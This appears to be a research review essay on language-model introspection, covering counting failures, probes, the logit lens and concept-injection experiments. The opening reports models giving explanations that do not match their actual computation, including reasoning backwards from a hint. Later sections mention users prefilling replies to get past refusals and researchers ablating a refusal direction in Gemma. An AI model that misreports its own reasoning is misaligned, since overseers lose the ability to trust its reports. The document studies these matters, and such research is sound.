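*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several other studies in which models' explanations systematically failed to describe the factors behind their decisions, and examines whether training could fix this. But explanations are not always wrong. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, Anthropic found features inside the model for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its explanation described a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to it.

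Some people apply the same reasoning to models' claims about consciousness. The essay *How I stopped being sure* describes its writer's earlier belief that models make such claims because humans do, or because AIs in science fiction do. The writer took Anthropic's research as further support but, as the title suggests, later became less confident.

### Philosophical objections

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that a self-report might depend on the right internal state and still not be introspection. She objects to the "lightweight" account of Comșa and Shanahan and of the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, who define introspection as a process by which a system represents its current mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. She makes three objections to this account and thinks any one of them would be enough to reject it.

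The first argument is that introspection needs a subject who persists while it takes place, and that language models don't have one. A novelist can write a convincing, detailed diary for a character, but the character does not introspect. Zakharova argues that a chatbot's persona is similar. A conversation is held together by a written record that the system rereads at each turn, and different computers may handle different turns. She accepts that models may have rich internal representations, but says that these don't constitute a subject. She also recognises the possible reply that a subject could exist briefly, during a single pass through the model.

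Her second objection, which doesn't depend on persistence, is that a model inferring its own state from text could be wrong about whose state it is. If you feel hungry, you may be wrong about whether the feeling is hunger, but it makes no sense to wonder whether you are the one feeling it. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. A model that judges its temperature setting from its own sentence about elephants lacks this immunity, because it could judge another model's sentence in the same way. Zakharova phrases the resulting question as "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?" She compares this to a person who rereads a paragraph they wrote and concludes that they must have been anxious at the time. The conclusion may be correct, and the anxiety may well have caused the muddled prose, but the person reached that conclusion by interpreting a text.

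The third objection is that self-monitoring is common, even in systems that don't introspect. The human immune system monitors the body without any introspection. A smart heating system can track the temperature in each room, adjust it and send reports to the owner's phone, and nobody thinks it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that room temperatures are not mental states. Zakharova replies that the mechanism for monitoring temperatures could be exactly the same as the one for monitoring mental states. If the heating system's readings happened to track a person's moods closely, that person could "introspect" by checking their phone.

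Comșa and Shanahan can respond that they deliberately left out immediacy and self-presence because both notions are contentious. That explains their choice of definition, but it doesn't show that the definition picks out anything special. *Introspection in LLMs* instead assumes that introspection means the same thing in humans, animals and AI, even if it works differently in each. On this assumption, a model needs more than the ability to interpret its own output, though it doesn't need a human kind of continuity.

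The best reply is probably to accept the objection about temperature and adopt a stricter definition that still doesn't require a persistent subject. Song, Lederman and colleagues propose one in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. In their example, a person uses a thermometer to check for a fever. The reading is accurate and the fever caused it, but anyone else could have read the same thermometer. They therefore define introspection as a process that gives information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

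This definition excludes the temperature judgement, since another model could read the same sentence with as little computation. It also excludes the heating system's reports if anyone with the phone can see them. But it leaves open whether a model could introspect by using its hidden states, and researchers can test this with concept injection.

The reply doesn't fully answer the third objection. A sealed thermostat with no display would have better access to its own reading than anyone outside, but it would seem strange to say it introspects. Lindsey's requirement of a metacognitive representation would help exclude such a device.

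A model may have to be a subject to have self-knowledge, or for its reports to be evidence of consciousness. But a user who wants to know how many tokens are left in a long task only needs to know whether the number in the reply depends on a count inside the model, and whether that count is accurate.

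## The view that the fact is held inside but lost before the answer

A model may also give a wrong count because it works out the right number in its earlier layers but later processing keeps that number out of the reply. On this view, the model that answered "14" to the fox question counted correctly but failed to report the result.

The main evidence comes from three studies published in April and May 2026. They tested open models with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. None asked the models for token counts directly, but in the study of repeated apples, counting words amounts to counting tokens.

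### Where the "8" comes from

Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 for ten apples, although Venkatesh could read the count from its hidden states with probes. He scored the probes by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (n_i - \hat{n}_i)^2}{\sum_i (n_i - \bar{n})^2}$$

where $n_i$ is the true count, $\hat{n}_i$ the probe's estimate and $\bar{n}$ the average count. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For lists of 3 to 15 apples, a score of 0.99 means a typical error of under 0.4 of an apple, so rounding usually gives the right number. The probe scored 0.997 at layer 14, the very layer where "8" takes the lead.

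Venkatesh applied the logit lens at three points inside each layer to find out where the 8 comes from. In layer 14, the leading number is 12 on entry and after the attention step, but 8 after the MLP block, so the MLP block writes the 8. When the list contains ten different words, the model answers correctly, and the MLP block in layer 16 brings "10" to the top. Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly and that the MLP block in layer 14 overwrites it with a fixed answer, which training has tied to lists of repeated words.

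Two of his own results fit this poorly. First, the number that the block displaces is 12, not 10, and it is 12 for every list of 8 to 15 apples. Whatever the probe is reading, it has not put the right number in the lead by the time the block acts. Second, removing the block does not bring the right answer back. Venkatesh set the block's output to zero and ran the model again:

| Apples in the list | Normal answer | Answer without the block |
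|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 |

The block affects the answer, because without it the model answers 16 for longer lists. But at ten apples, other parts of the model must also contribute to the answer 8. Removing the block also makes the answer for eight apples wrong, and that was the only one the model had right.

Llama-3.2-3B is a better example of overwriting. It answers 14 for ten apples. "10" is the leading answer at layers 24 and 25, but an MLP block at layer 26 restores 14. When Venkatesh replaced that block's output with its average over lists of different words, the model gave the right answer for 8, 9 and 11 apples and was off by one for 10, 12 and 15. Setting the output to zero worked less well, and the model still answered 14 for ten apples.

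The separators between words also affect the count in some models. If commas, line breaks or vertical bars separate the words, Llama-3.2-3B counts ten apples correctly, and the block at layer 26 pushes away from 14 instead of towards it. With commas, Llama-3.2-1B still answers 8 and also starts to miscount lists of different words. The paper's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B are inconsistent, since the main results show commas correcting the answer but an appendix reports that no separator does. The repeated item can also matter, as Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 for ten copies of "cat" or "the" but correctly counts ten 1s or ten 0s.

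Two larger models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, count ten apples correctly without help. Probes can also read the count in these models, but at the final layer they score only 0.86 and 0.84, compared with more than 0.99 in Llama-3.2-1B, which gets the count wrong. A probe's score is evidently a poor guide to whether a model will answer correctly.

### Letter counts that fade

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta and colleagues looked for something similar in letter counting, where small models do little better than chance. They gave the models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and examined the prediction for the next token. For each letter, they fitted probes on some words and tested them on others.

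At the last token of the word, the probes found the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers of every model. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes for the letters inside a single token exceeded 90% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the whole prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. So part of the information fails to reach that last token, and this loss happens before any late layer can suppress the information.

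To measure suppression, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer and calculated

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{the model's eventual answer}) - P(\text{the correct answer})$$

They averaged this gap over about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap widened most in the last two layers, by about 4 percentage points at the second-last MLP block, 9 at the final attention step and 8 at the final MLP block. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP block caused nearly all of the widening, about 7.5 points. Larger models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and versions trained to follow instructions showed much the same pattern.

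This measure may make suppression look stronger than it is. In early layers, the lens gives neither number much probability, so the gap starts near zero. It must end above zero, because the researchers selected only wrong answers. The gap would therefore widen even in a model that never had the right count and defaulted to "1".

They also tried activation patching, which copies hidden states from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see how the answer changes. For example, they might copy states from a prompt about the a's in "apple" into one about the p's. If some component carried the letter count to the answer, copying its output should change the second prompt's answer to the first's. No attention head did this reliably. One head in Qwen's final layer consistently made the correct answer less likely. This is better evidence of suppression than the widening gap, but it comes from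 only one head in one model.

### A count that the output step cannot read

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, gives a different reason for the loss. The final step scores each token $k$ by multiplying the last hidden state $h$ by that token's row $w_k$ of the output matrix $W_U$. Suppose the model stores the count along some direction $c$, so that a higher count moves the state by $\delta c$. Leaving aside the rescaling before the final step, the score for a digit then changes by

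$$w_k \cdot (h + \delta c) - w_k \cdot h = \delta\,(w_k \cdot c)$$

If $w_k$ and $c$ are at right angles, this is zero, so the count can change without affecting the digit's score. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how close they are to being at right angles. It is 0 at right angles and 1 when the vectors point the same way.

Garcia worked mainly with Qwen3-8B. His prompts contain a passage that mentions some cats and other animals, such as dogs, then ask how many cats there are. Probes predicted the count with $R^2$ above 0.99. But the absolute cosine between the probes' directions and the output rows for numbers averaged 0.016, and no layer's average exceeded 0.032. Random directions average 0.013, so the output step seems no better able to read the count than to read noise. By contrast, a probe for the model's next token had a cosine of 0.115.

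He attributes this to training, which pulls each digit's row towards the average hidden state that precedes that digit in text. Most digits appear in places such as dates and numbered lists, and few result from counting. He tested this explanation by training the digit rows further. Training on sums such as "3+4=7" barely changed the cosine, while training on counting examples raised it from 0.007 to 0.028 and raised accuracy to 51.5%.

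Garcia then compared two repairs. The first retrained only the nine output rows for the digits 1 to 9, or 36,864 weights. When he considered only the scores of those nine digits, accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7%. When the model could write freely, accuracy was 0%. In a closely matched test, the repaired model never produced a digit within its first eight tokens, so it could not answer correctly.

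The second repair left the output rows alone and added small trainable matrices to the attention steps, a method called LoRA. The matrices contained 7.67 million parameters, about a thousandth of the model's total. Accuracy in free writing rose from 7.2% to an average of 83.1% across five training runs, which ranged from 71.5% to 89.0%. The 7.2% and 83.1% aren't quite comparable, because the second figure also covers letter counting and addition. Three runs on animal counting alone reached 94.5% to 97.0%. Garcia infers that attention has to strengthen the count as it passes through the layers before the output step can use it.

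The repair is weaker evidence for this view than it looks, because a model trained on counting examples may learn to count from scratch instead of learning to output a count it already had. Attention also does not seem to be the only place to intervene. In a comparison with one run per variant, changing only the feed-forward blocks reached 96%, while the attention repair reached 63.5%. Garcia argues that the feed-forward change works differently, because the correct digit still ranked far down under the logit lens.

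The cosines also depend on how one finds the count's direction. A probe's weights are the ones that best separate the count from everything else in the state, and they may not point in the direction the state moves as the count rises. Garcia also tried the difference between the average states for different counts, which is closer to what the equation describes. This gave a cosine of 0.038, which is still small but about three times the random figure.

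Another result is harder to reconcile with the theory. Garcia wrote more natural prompts, such as "In the park, I saw ...", and Qwen3-8B answered 88.7% of them correctly, even though the cosine was 0.015, as low as before. If a cosine this low kept the count out of the answer, the model should have failed on most of these prompts too. Garcia takes the result as a sign that the bottleneck is general, because using the probe's estimate in place of the model's answer raised accuracy to 96.3%.

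### Overwriting or misalignment

The two explanations are partly compatible. "Overwriting" is slightly misleading, because an MLP block adds to the residual stream without erasing what is there. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe can still read the count after layer 14. The block seems to strongly favour "8" while leaving the count in place, and a count that barely affects the digit scores would be easy to outweigh.

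The two explanations predict different things in the middle layers. If a late block overwrites the answer, the correct number should lead under the logit lens and then lose its lead. If the count is misaligned with the output rows, the correct number should rarely lead at any layer. Results from Qwen3-8B favour misalignment. The correct number led on 41.6% of prompts at the best layer and 38.6% at the last, so the late layers reduced accuracy only slightly. On prompts the model got wrong, the correct number led in an average of only 2.4 of the 36 layers, compared with 15.5 on prompts it got right.

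Other models show the opposite pattern. Ait Hou and colleagues examined cases where Qwen 2.5 32B miscounts a list of 11 words as 12. They supplied the first digit, "1", and looked at the prediction for the second. The correct digit, also "1", was ahead in the middle layers, but by the end the model gave it a probability of only 0.111, compared with 0.885 for "2".

If overwriting is the cause, removing or weakening the responsible block should restore the answer. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of one late MLP block. On lists of 11, 13 or 15 words that the model had miscounted, this corrected about 20% of the errors in Qwen 2.5 32B and 25% in the 14B version. It corrected only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. In Qwen, the change also made 182 correct answers wrong while fixing 84 wrong ones. Late blocks clearly contribute to the errors, but there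 is no single block to switch off to get the count.

Commas are a problem for the simplest version of the misalignment theory, because the output rows are the same whether or not the list has commas. The theory can still explain the effect if punctuation changes the direction along which the model stores the count. Garcia's results give this some support, since the count directions for his natural and artificial prompts were nearly at right angles. The overwriting theory can explain the effect without this extra assumption, because commas change the state that enters the block, so the block no longer pushes towards 14.

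No one seems to have run both sets of tests on the same model and prompts. Measuring the cosines in Llama-3.2-1B on the apple lists and retraining its digit rows would show whether its count is misaligned as well as outweighed.

A model that answers "8" for lists of repeated words or "1" for letters behaves much as the learned-text view would predict. The late-loss view adds that the model also held the right count internally, and the evidence for that comes almost entirely from probes.

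### Whether a readable count is a known count

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a count a probe can read may be left over from earlier processing, with no later layer using it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in vision models that count objects in images, the count can be readable from states that don't affect the answer. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the states at the objects' positions, but swapping those states for others did not change the answer. In the middle layers, swapping the states at those positions did change the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

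*RepProbe* (2026), a study of video models that miscount repeated actions, used a linear probe to find the correct count in the same final state from which the output step produces the answer. The output step is also linear, so the probe has no more computing power than that step. This is a good reply to the suspicion that the probe does the counting itself. The result shows that some linear function of the state gives the count, but the model's output weights are a different function, which also has to serve every other token.

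#### Reading the length of the prompt

Venkatesh's probes may also be detecting the position of the last token instead of the count. A language model needs some information about position to process word order, and that could be enough for an almost perfect probe. His 13 prompts include no case where the length changes and the count stays the same. He also fit probes on lists of different words, where they were somewhat less accurate, but those prompts get longer as the count rises too.

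This objection is weaker than it seems for the fox question, because the user is asking for the number of tokens. A model with access to the positions of the first and last tokens has enough information to calculate that number. But it would still have to subtract one position from the other, and a probe that reads the last position doesn't show that any part of the model does this.

Ait Hou and colleagues used more prompts and better controls. They fitted probes on 520 lists of common words, and on the lists that a model got wrong, the probe still predicted the true count 85% to 96% of the time. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 7%. Always guessing the most common count would have been right 11% to 26% of the time. A probe for the wrong number that the model was about to give was right only 40% to 76% of the time, so the first probe was not just detecting the model's upcoming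 answer.

Prompt length remains a problem here, because each common word in the researchers' examples is one token. The probes also failed outside their training range. A probe fitted on lists of 3 to 10 items estimated about 10 for every list of 11 to 15. If the model kept a general-purpose tally, the signal should keep rising as lists get longer.

The letter-counting study avoids much of this difficulty by testing its probes on new words. Datta and colleagues did not run control tasks, in which a probe is trained on random labels, on the grounds that a probe cannot memorise words it was not trained on. That is reasonable, but a probe could still use clues such as word length, since longer words tend to contain more copies of a letter. Word length alone would probably not get a probe to 80%.

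Of the three studies, Garcia's controls best for passage length. He combined every count with four passage lengths, three ways of spacing the animals and three levels of distraction, so passage length predicts the number of cats poorly. Shuffling the labels reduced $R^2$ from 0.99 to slightly below zero. His probes are therefore the best evidence of the three that a count exists inside a model that answers wrongly.

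His evidence that the model answers wrongly is weaker. Before any repair, Qwen3-8B's accuracy in free writing on the artificial prompts was 0.1%, 7.2%, 25.5% or 38.8%, depending on how he worded the prompts, how many tokens he allowed and which samples he used. In the test that gave 0.1%, the model began with phrases such as "Let's see, I need to count" and ran out of its 15 tokens before giving a number. At least some of the failure therefore occurred because the model didn't answer immediately, and part of the improvement from 7.2% to 83.1% may come from teaching it to start with a digit.

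#### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

The most persuasive cases for hidden knowledge are those where a probe finds the right answer and the model gives a wrong one. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show why even this doesn't prove that the model lost the information before the output. Suppose the correct answer $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final state stores it exactly. Let the model's scores be

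$$\text{score}(0) = 0, \qquad \text{score}(1) = Z - 2$$

The second score is always −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0. It is wrong whenever $Z$ is 1, while a probe on the state is always right. But the second score also reveals $Z$. The scores contain all the information that the state does, and the error arises only because the model picks the highest score.

A fairer test fits one decoder on the final state and another on the scores. If the state's decoder is reliably better, the output step has probably lost information. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this test on Pythia-1.4B, using a task in which the model must recall which words the prompt had paired. On 193 errors from a late stage of training, the two decoders performed about equally well. The decoders had only 20 training examples per possible answer, and the task wasn't counting, so the result doesn't apply directly to the apples.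 The same comparison would be easy to run with the apples. Llama-3.2-1B keeps "10" among its top five, which suggests that its scores retain at least some of the information.

Changing the count inside a model and seeing whether its answer follows would better show whether the model uses that count. Ait Hou and colleagues came close to this test. For each miscounted list, they took the average state for the true count, subtracted the average state for the number the model had given, and added the difference to the hidden state. At best, this corrected 33% of the odd-length errors in Qwen 2.5 32B, 43% in the 14B version and 28% in Gemma 2 27B, so the states for different counts do influence the answer. But a similar shift away from the number the model favoured also made correct answers wrong, and Gemma's accuracy fell to 35% on a control set it had counted perfectly.

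## The view that models have narrow access to their own states

Ait Hou and colleagues changed models' counts by altering their hidden states, but they didn't ask the models whether anything inside them had changed. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, asked the company's Claude models that question. He concludes that they have some "functional introspective awareness". They can report a few kinds of fact about their own states through routes inside the network, but most of their attempts fail.

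He thinks the most mundane explanation for his results is that the model has a few separate circuits, each suited to one narrow task. His experiments give no evidence that it has a general ability to answer questions about its own states. A model could therefore have a circuit for reporting an out-of-place concept but none for turning a token count into a numeral. On this view, the wrong answer to the fox question is a poor guide to the model's other self-reports. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) similarly distinguishes the J-space, a small set of word-linked patterns that Claude can report on, from other representations that it reports less readily.

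### How concept injection works

Lindsey made concept vectors for 50 words by subtraction, as in the sushi example. For bread, he prompted the model with "Tell me about bread", recorded the hidden state at one layer, at the last token before the reply, and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 baseline words.

The model then reads a message from a researcher who claims to be able to inject "thoughts" into its mind and to do so on half the trials. The researcher ends by asking whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Lindsey adds the vector at every token from the line break before this question until the end of the reply, at the layer he took it from. He tests strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread through the network, with 50 trials for each combination. On control trials, he adds no vector.

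Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the replies. A reply passes if it is coherent, claims to detect a thought and names the right concept. The claim must come before the concept word appears or at the same time.

This last rule enforces the internality criterion. The vector makes the model more likely to write the word, so the word can appear before the model has claimed to notice anything. The model could then infer from its own text, as any reader could, that something was wrong. In one trial with a late-layer injection of "amphitheaters", the model denied detecting a thought and wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters". It then broke off and reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. That reply fails because the word appeared before the model reported the injection. A reply that opens with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" can't be based on such an inference,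 because nothing in the text so far has to do with amphitheaters.

Naming the concept afterwards is less remarkable, because the injection continues while the model writes and makes the right word likely, as in the "love" example. Lindsey accepts this, so the main evidence for introspection is the model's "yes".

### What Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported

Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, more often than the older Claude models he tested. The released models had no false positives in 100 control trials.

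With 50 trials per setting, 20% means about ten successes, so the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 33%. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although choosing the best of many settings tends to inflate the success rate.

The result depends heavily on the layer and strength of the injection. In Opus 4.1, success peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network. At later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without recognising it as an injected thought. Strengths 2 and 4 worked best. With weaker injections, the model usually denied noticing an injected thought. Stronger ones caused what Lindsey calls "brain damage", in which the model writes about the concept instead of answering the question. With a strong "vegetables" vector, for example, it wrote that fruits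 and vegetables were good for it.

The kind of vector also matters. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It detected no random vectors until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that size it detected only 9 in 100.

Lindsey tested whether the vectors simply make the model more inclined to say yes by injecting the same vectors while asking 20 questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The share of yes answers did not rise. Lindsey also tested whether the model claims a detection because that gives it an opening to talk about the injected concept. When the prompt was changed so that the model could talk about any concept after a "no", it still detected 18% of injections over 50 trials.

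These controls make both explanations less likely, but it may be harder to bias a model towards answering "yes" to an obvious factual question than to a strange question about its own mind. The controls also don't show what the model is detecting, and Singh and colleagues argue that it may be anomalies in general.

Opus 4.1 did much worse when the prompt didn't mention injection. When Lindsey asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies hinted at the injected concept. In one, the model described "grand concert halls or amphitheaters" made of cognitive structure.

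### Thoughts, text and intentions

Lindsey built his vectors from the model's reactions to text, so injecting one might make the model behave as if it had read the word. He tested this in his second experiment by showing the model an ordinary sentence and injecting an unrelated concept over the sentence's tokens. In one run he asked the model which word it thought about as it read the sentence, and in another he asked it to repeat the sentence.

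At moderate strengths, Opus 4.1 could name a word related to the injected concept and copy the sentence exactly. All the models did well above chance on the two tasks combined, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. So the injection doesn't simply overwrite the input. But a model asked for a word can turn its current state directly into language, so this experiment provides little evidence of a metacognitive representation. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads, the units within an attention step, retrieve the text and others retrieve the concept. He also found that the Opus models did much worse without the instruction "Answer immediately".

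In the third experiment, Lindsey shows the model a sentence, asks which word comes to mind, and then writes the model's reply himself, using a random word such as "bread". Developers call this prefilling, and some users do it to get a model to do things it would otherwise refuse. Lindsey then asks the model whether it meant to say "bread", rather than whether it detects an injection, and it usually calls the word an accident.

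A model could work this out by rereading the conversation and judging that "bread" was an unlikely answer. It could also compare the word with its earlier hidden states, which contain something like a prediction of what it was about to say. To tell these apart, Lindsey injected the bread vector over the original sentence, before the prefilled reply. The text stayed the same, but the model disowned the word less often and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it.

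Two controls support the second explanation. Injecting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, so a general disturbance is not enough to produce it. Injecting the bread vector after the reply, during the question, did not have the effect either, so the model's answer depends on its state before the word appeared.

This is arguably the best of the four experiments, because in ordinary use a model might check whether its output matches an earlier intention. It also shows how such a check can go wrong. The model's claim to have meant "bread" depends on an internal state, but the claim isn't true, because Lindsey chose the word and inserted that state.

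The effect was strongest when the injection was made slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1's layers. Injecting at the layer that worked best in the first two experiments did not produce it. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the abilities rely on different mechanisms, and it is his main evidence that models' access to their own states is narrow.

The fourth experiment tests whether models can control a state, not just report it. Lindsey asked models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states and the vector for that word. In another condition, he told them not to think about the word. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, though most still represented it above the baseline in the second condition.

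Promising the model a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as instructing it to do so. Mentioning the word in a positive or negative sentence, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", had much less effect or none. In Opus 4.1, the word's representation faded to the baseline by the last layer, so the model could hold the word in its hidden states without becoming more likely to write it. In the Claude 3 models, the representation did not fade completely.

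Lindsey notes that this ability may not require introspection. Attention could carry the word forward from the instruction, and the instruction could control how much attention the word gets. A model can regulate a state in this way without representing that it is in that state.

### An injection the model denies

Lindsey judged the models' written answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) instead examined the probabilities that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, assigned to possible answers. They also changed the timing of the injection.

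When a model processes a token, each layer stores vectors called keys and values, which attention uses at later positions. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a user's message and a fixed reply, a pair of brackets. They then stopped the injection, kept the stored keys and values, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. They supplied the words "The answer is" and measured the probability that "yes" would come next.

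This removes two complications in Lindsey's first experiment. The model has written nothing under the influence of the injection, so it has no odd wording to interpret, and no vector is being added to its states while it answers. Any effect of the injection on the answer must come through the stored keys and values.

*Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, which Pearson-Vogel wrote under the name vgel, describes an early example. After an injection of "cat", the model replied that there had been no injected thought, but the probability of "yes" rose from 0.15% to 0.52%. Someone reading only the replies would almost never notice this difference.

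A simple formula shows why such a small change can matter. Suppose the model has a default reluctance $b$ to say yes, and an injection pushes it towards yes by an amount $s$:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \begin{cases} -b & \text{without injection} \\ s - b & \text{with injection} \end{cases}$$

"No" remains the more likely answer whenever $s$ is smaller than $b$. A denial therefore shows only that the injection's effect was too small to overcome the bias toward "no", and the injection may still have made "yes" more likely. Comparing the odds of a "yes" with and without the injection gives $s$. In the cat example, $s$ is about 1.2, so the injection multiplied those odds by about 3.5.

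#### The effect of the prompt

The researchers then added a document to the prompt. It explains how information from earlier tokens can reach later ones inside a model, says that models can therefore introspect in principle, and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The table shows the average probability of "yes" over nine concepts, with figures from *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a summary by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues. The last column, $s$, is approximate because it is calculated from those averages.

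| Document added to the prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Push towards "yes" ($s$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4 |
| Filler text of the same length | 0.8% | 4.8% | 1.8 |
| Explanation of how models could introspect | 0.8% | 39.9% | 4.4 |
| Poetic text about attention | 46.9% | 30.2% | −0.7 |

The explanation raised the model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while the false alarm rate rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. If the explanation had only made the model more likely to say yes in general, the same roughly fourfold increase in odds would have raised sensitivity to about 1.2%. The injection had a larger effect on the answer when the explanation was present.

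Some of this may come from the length of the prompt, because a longer message gives the researchers more tokens to inject into. On average, filler text helped much less than the explanation. In the earlier cat example, however, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.02% to 4.2% with filler and from 0.8% to 53% with the explanation. $s$ is about 5 in both cases, even though the second increase is much larger in percentage points. In that example, the explanation seems to have reduced the model's reluctance without making it more sensitive than the filler did.

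Accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates with and without injection, for which guessing gives 50%. When they asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy ranged from 68% to 84% depending on the document, and was highest with filler text. When they asked directly about injected thoughts, it ranged from 42% to 70%. Telling the model, falsely, that they had retrained its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth, so the model evidently can't tell what kind of intervention has taken place.

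Accurate information doesn't help every model. With the direct question, the explanation lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. Qwen2.5-72B reached 89% with the same explanation.

#### Detection in the middle layers

In Qwen-32B, the logit lens shows a difference between the answers in the injected and normal runs only from around layer 48, although the injection ends at layer 42. The difference is largest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approaches 100% in the best conditions, and it falls sharply in the last two or three layers. Similarly, correct list lengths in Qwen 2.5 32B rank highest in the middle layers but not by the end.

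vgel found a smaller rise in the probability of "yes" in these layers even without an injection, so the evidence for detection is the difference between the two runs, not a high probability alone. The lens may also exaggerate how close the model comes to a correct answer, because later layers still process these states.

If the model only registered noise, it shouldn't be able to tell one concept from another. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts and used the lens to read which number it favoured. They measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice, which is 0 bits if the choice is unrelated to the concept and $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits if the model is always right. With the direct question, the explanation raised this from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. The best of their 24 combinations of question and document reached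 1.66 bits.

In that best case, the model picked "programming" 99.9% of the time when it was the injected concept and "death" 89% of the time, but it never identified cats or bread, even though the cat vector had raised "yes" to 53%. A model may be able to report that something is present without identifying it.

In the researchers' control questions, injection moved the answers to clear factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, but it moved the answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 points. In several conditions, it moved the answers to confusing questions more than it moved the answers about injection. This supports the worry about Lindsey's underwater question. Obvious questions are not a sufficient control, because an injection may have more influence when the model is already unsure.

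### Why a denial is weak evidence

Developers often train models to disclaim thoughts and feelings, which would increase the reluctance $b$ whether or not the model can detect anything. In one of Lindsey's trials with an "ocean" vector, Opus 4.1 denied detecting a thought, then added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed, so the concept was plainly affecting its reply. Lindsey counts this as a failure but allows that a habit of refusal might have masked a detection.

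He also tested unreleased versions of the Claude models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. Some of the older models did better in these versions, though several versions also raised many false alarms.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested the idea more directly by removing a direction associated with refusing requests from the hidden states of Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. Detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which the model also named the right concept rose less, from 4.6% to 24.1%. Since false alarms increased far less than correct detections, the model must have had information about the injections that it wasn't reporting. Vgel and colleagues suggest that Lindsey's 20% may likewise be a lower bound.

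The formula gives a way to test this argument, which could otherwise excuse any negative result because a hidden ability is always possible. If a model has no access to the injection, $s$ should be zero in its probabilities and at every layer, however the researchers phrase the question. If the model denied the injection and there was also no measurable difference between injected and normal runs, that would be much stronger evidence against the ability than the denial alone.

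The same reasoning applies to a "yes". The base models that Lindsey tested, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, often claimed to detect thoughts. They did so about as readily when nothing had been injected, so their claims gave no information about whether a thought was there.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't know why the signal fades in the last layers. Training on human feedback may discourage claims of unusual abilities. The original training text may also make such claims unlikely, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on a cautious answer.

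### What the holders of this view concede

Lindsey treats only the model's detection and naming of the concept as verified. Opus 4.1 may be making it up when it adds that a thought feels as if someone had turned on a light in a dark room. He used only a few prompts, and his vectors may represent something in the model other than the intended concepts.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues make the narrower claim that models can report an intervention. They accept that a model could answer the vague question about salience because the concept is still active, without representing that anyone put it there. Their list test can't rule this out either. They chose the nine concepts by hand and have not identified the circuits involved. Results from other models remain mixed, and Shiller (2026) calls a year of such experiments "fairly messy" in *LLM Introspection*.

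Injection is artificial, which is the most important limit on applying these results to token counts. Developers don't train models on injected concepts, so whatever detects them must have developed for some other purpose, and Lindsey says it is unclear how far the results carry over to natural conditions. An injected concept stands out because it doesn't fit the conversation, so a circuit that detects it might not respond at all to a token count produced during normal reading, which would fit.

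## Whether a question can bring an unreported count into the answer

A more natural test than concept injection would use a number that the model computes itself and relies on when it writes. If self-reports are only learned text, the model's answer to a question about that number should not depend on the value it computed. On the late-loss view, the right number should be a strong candidate for the answer until the last layers favor a different one. If models have narrow access to their own states, they might be able to report some of these numbers when asked, but not others.

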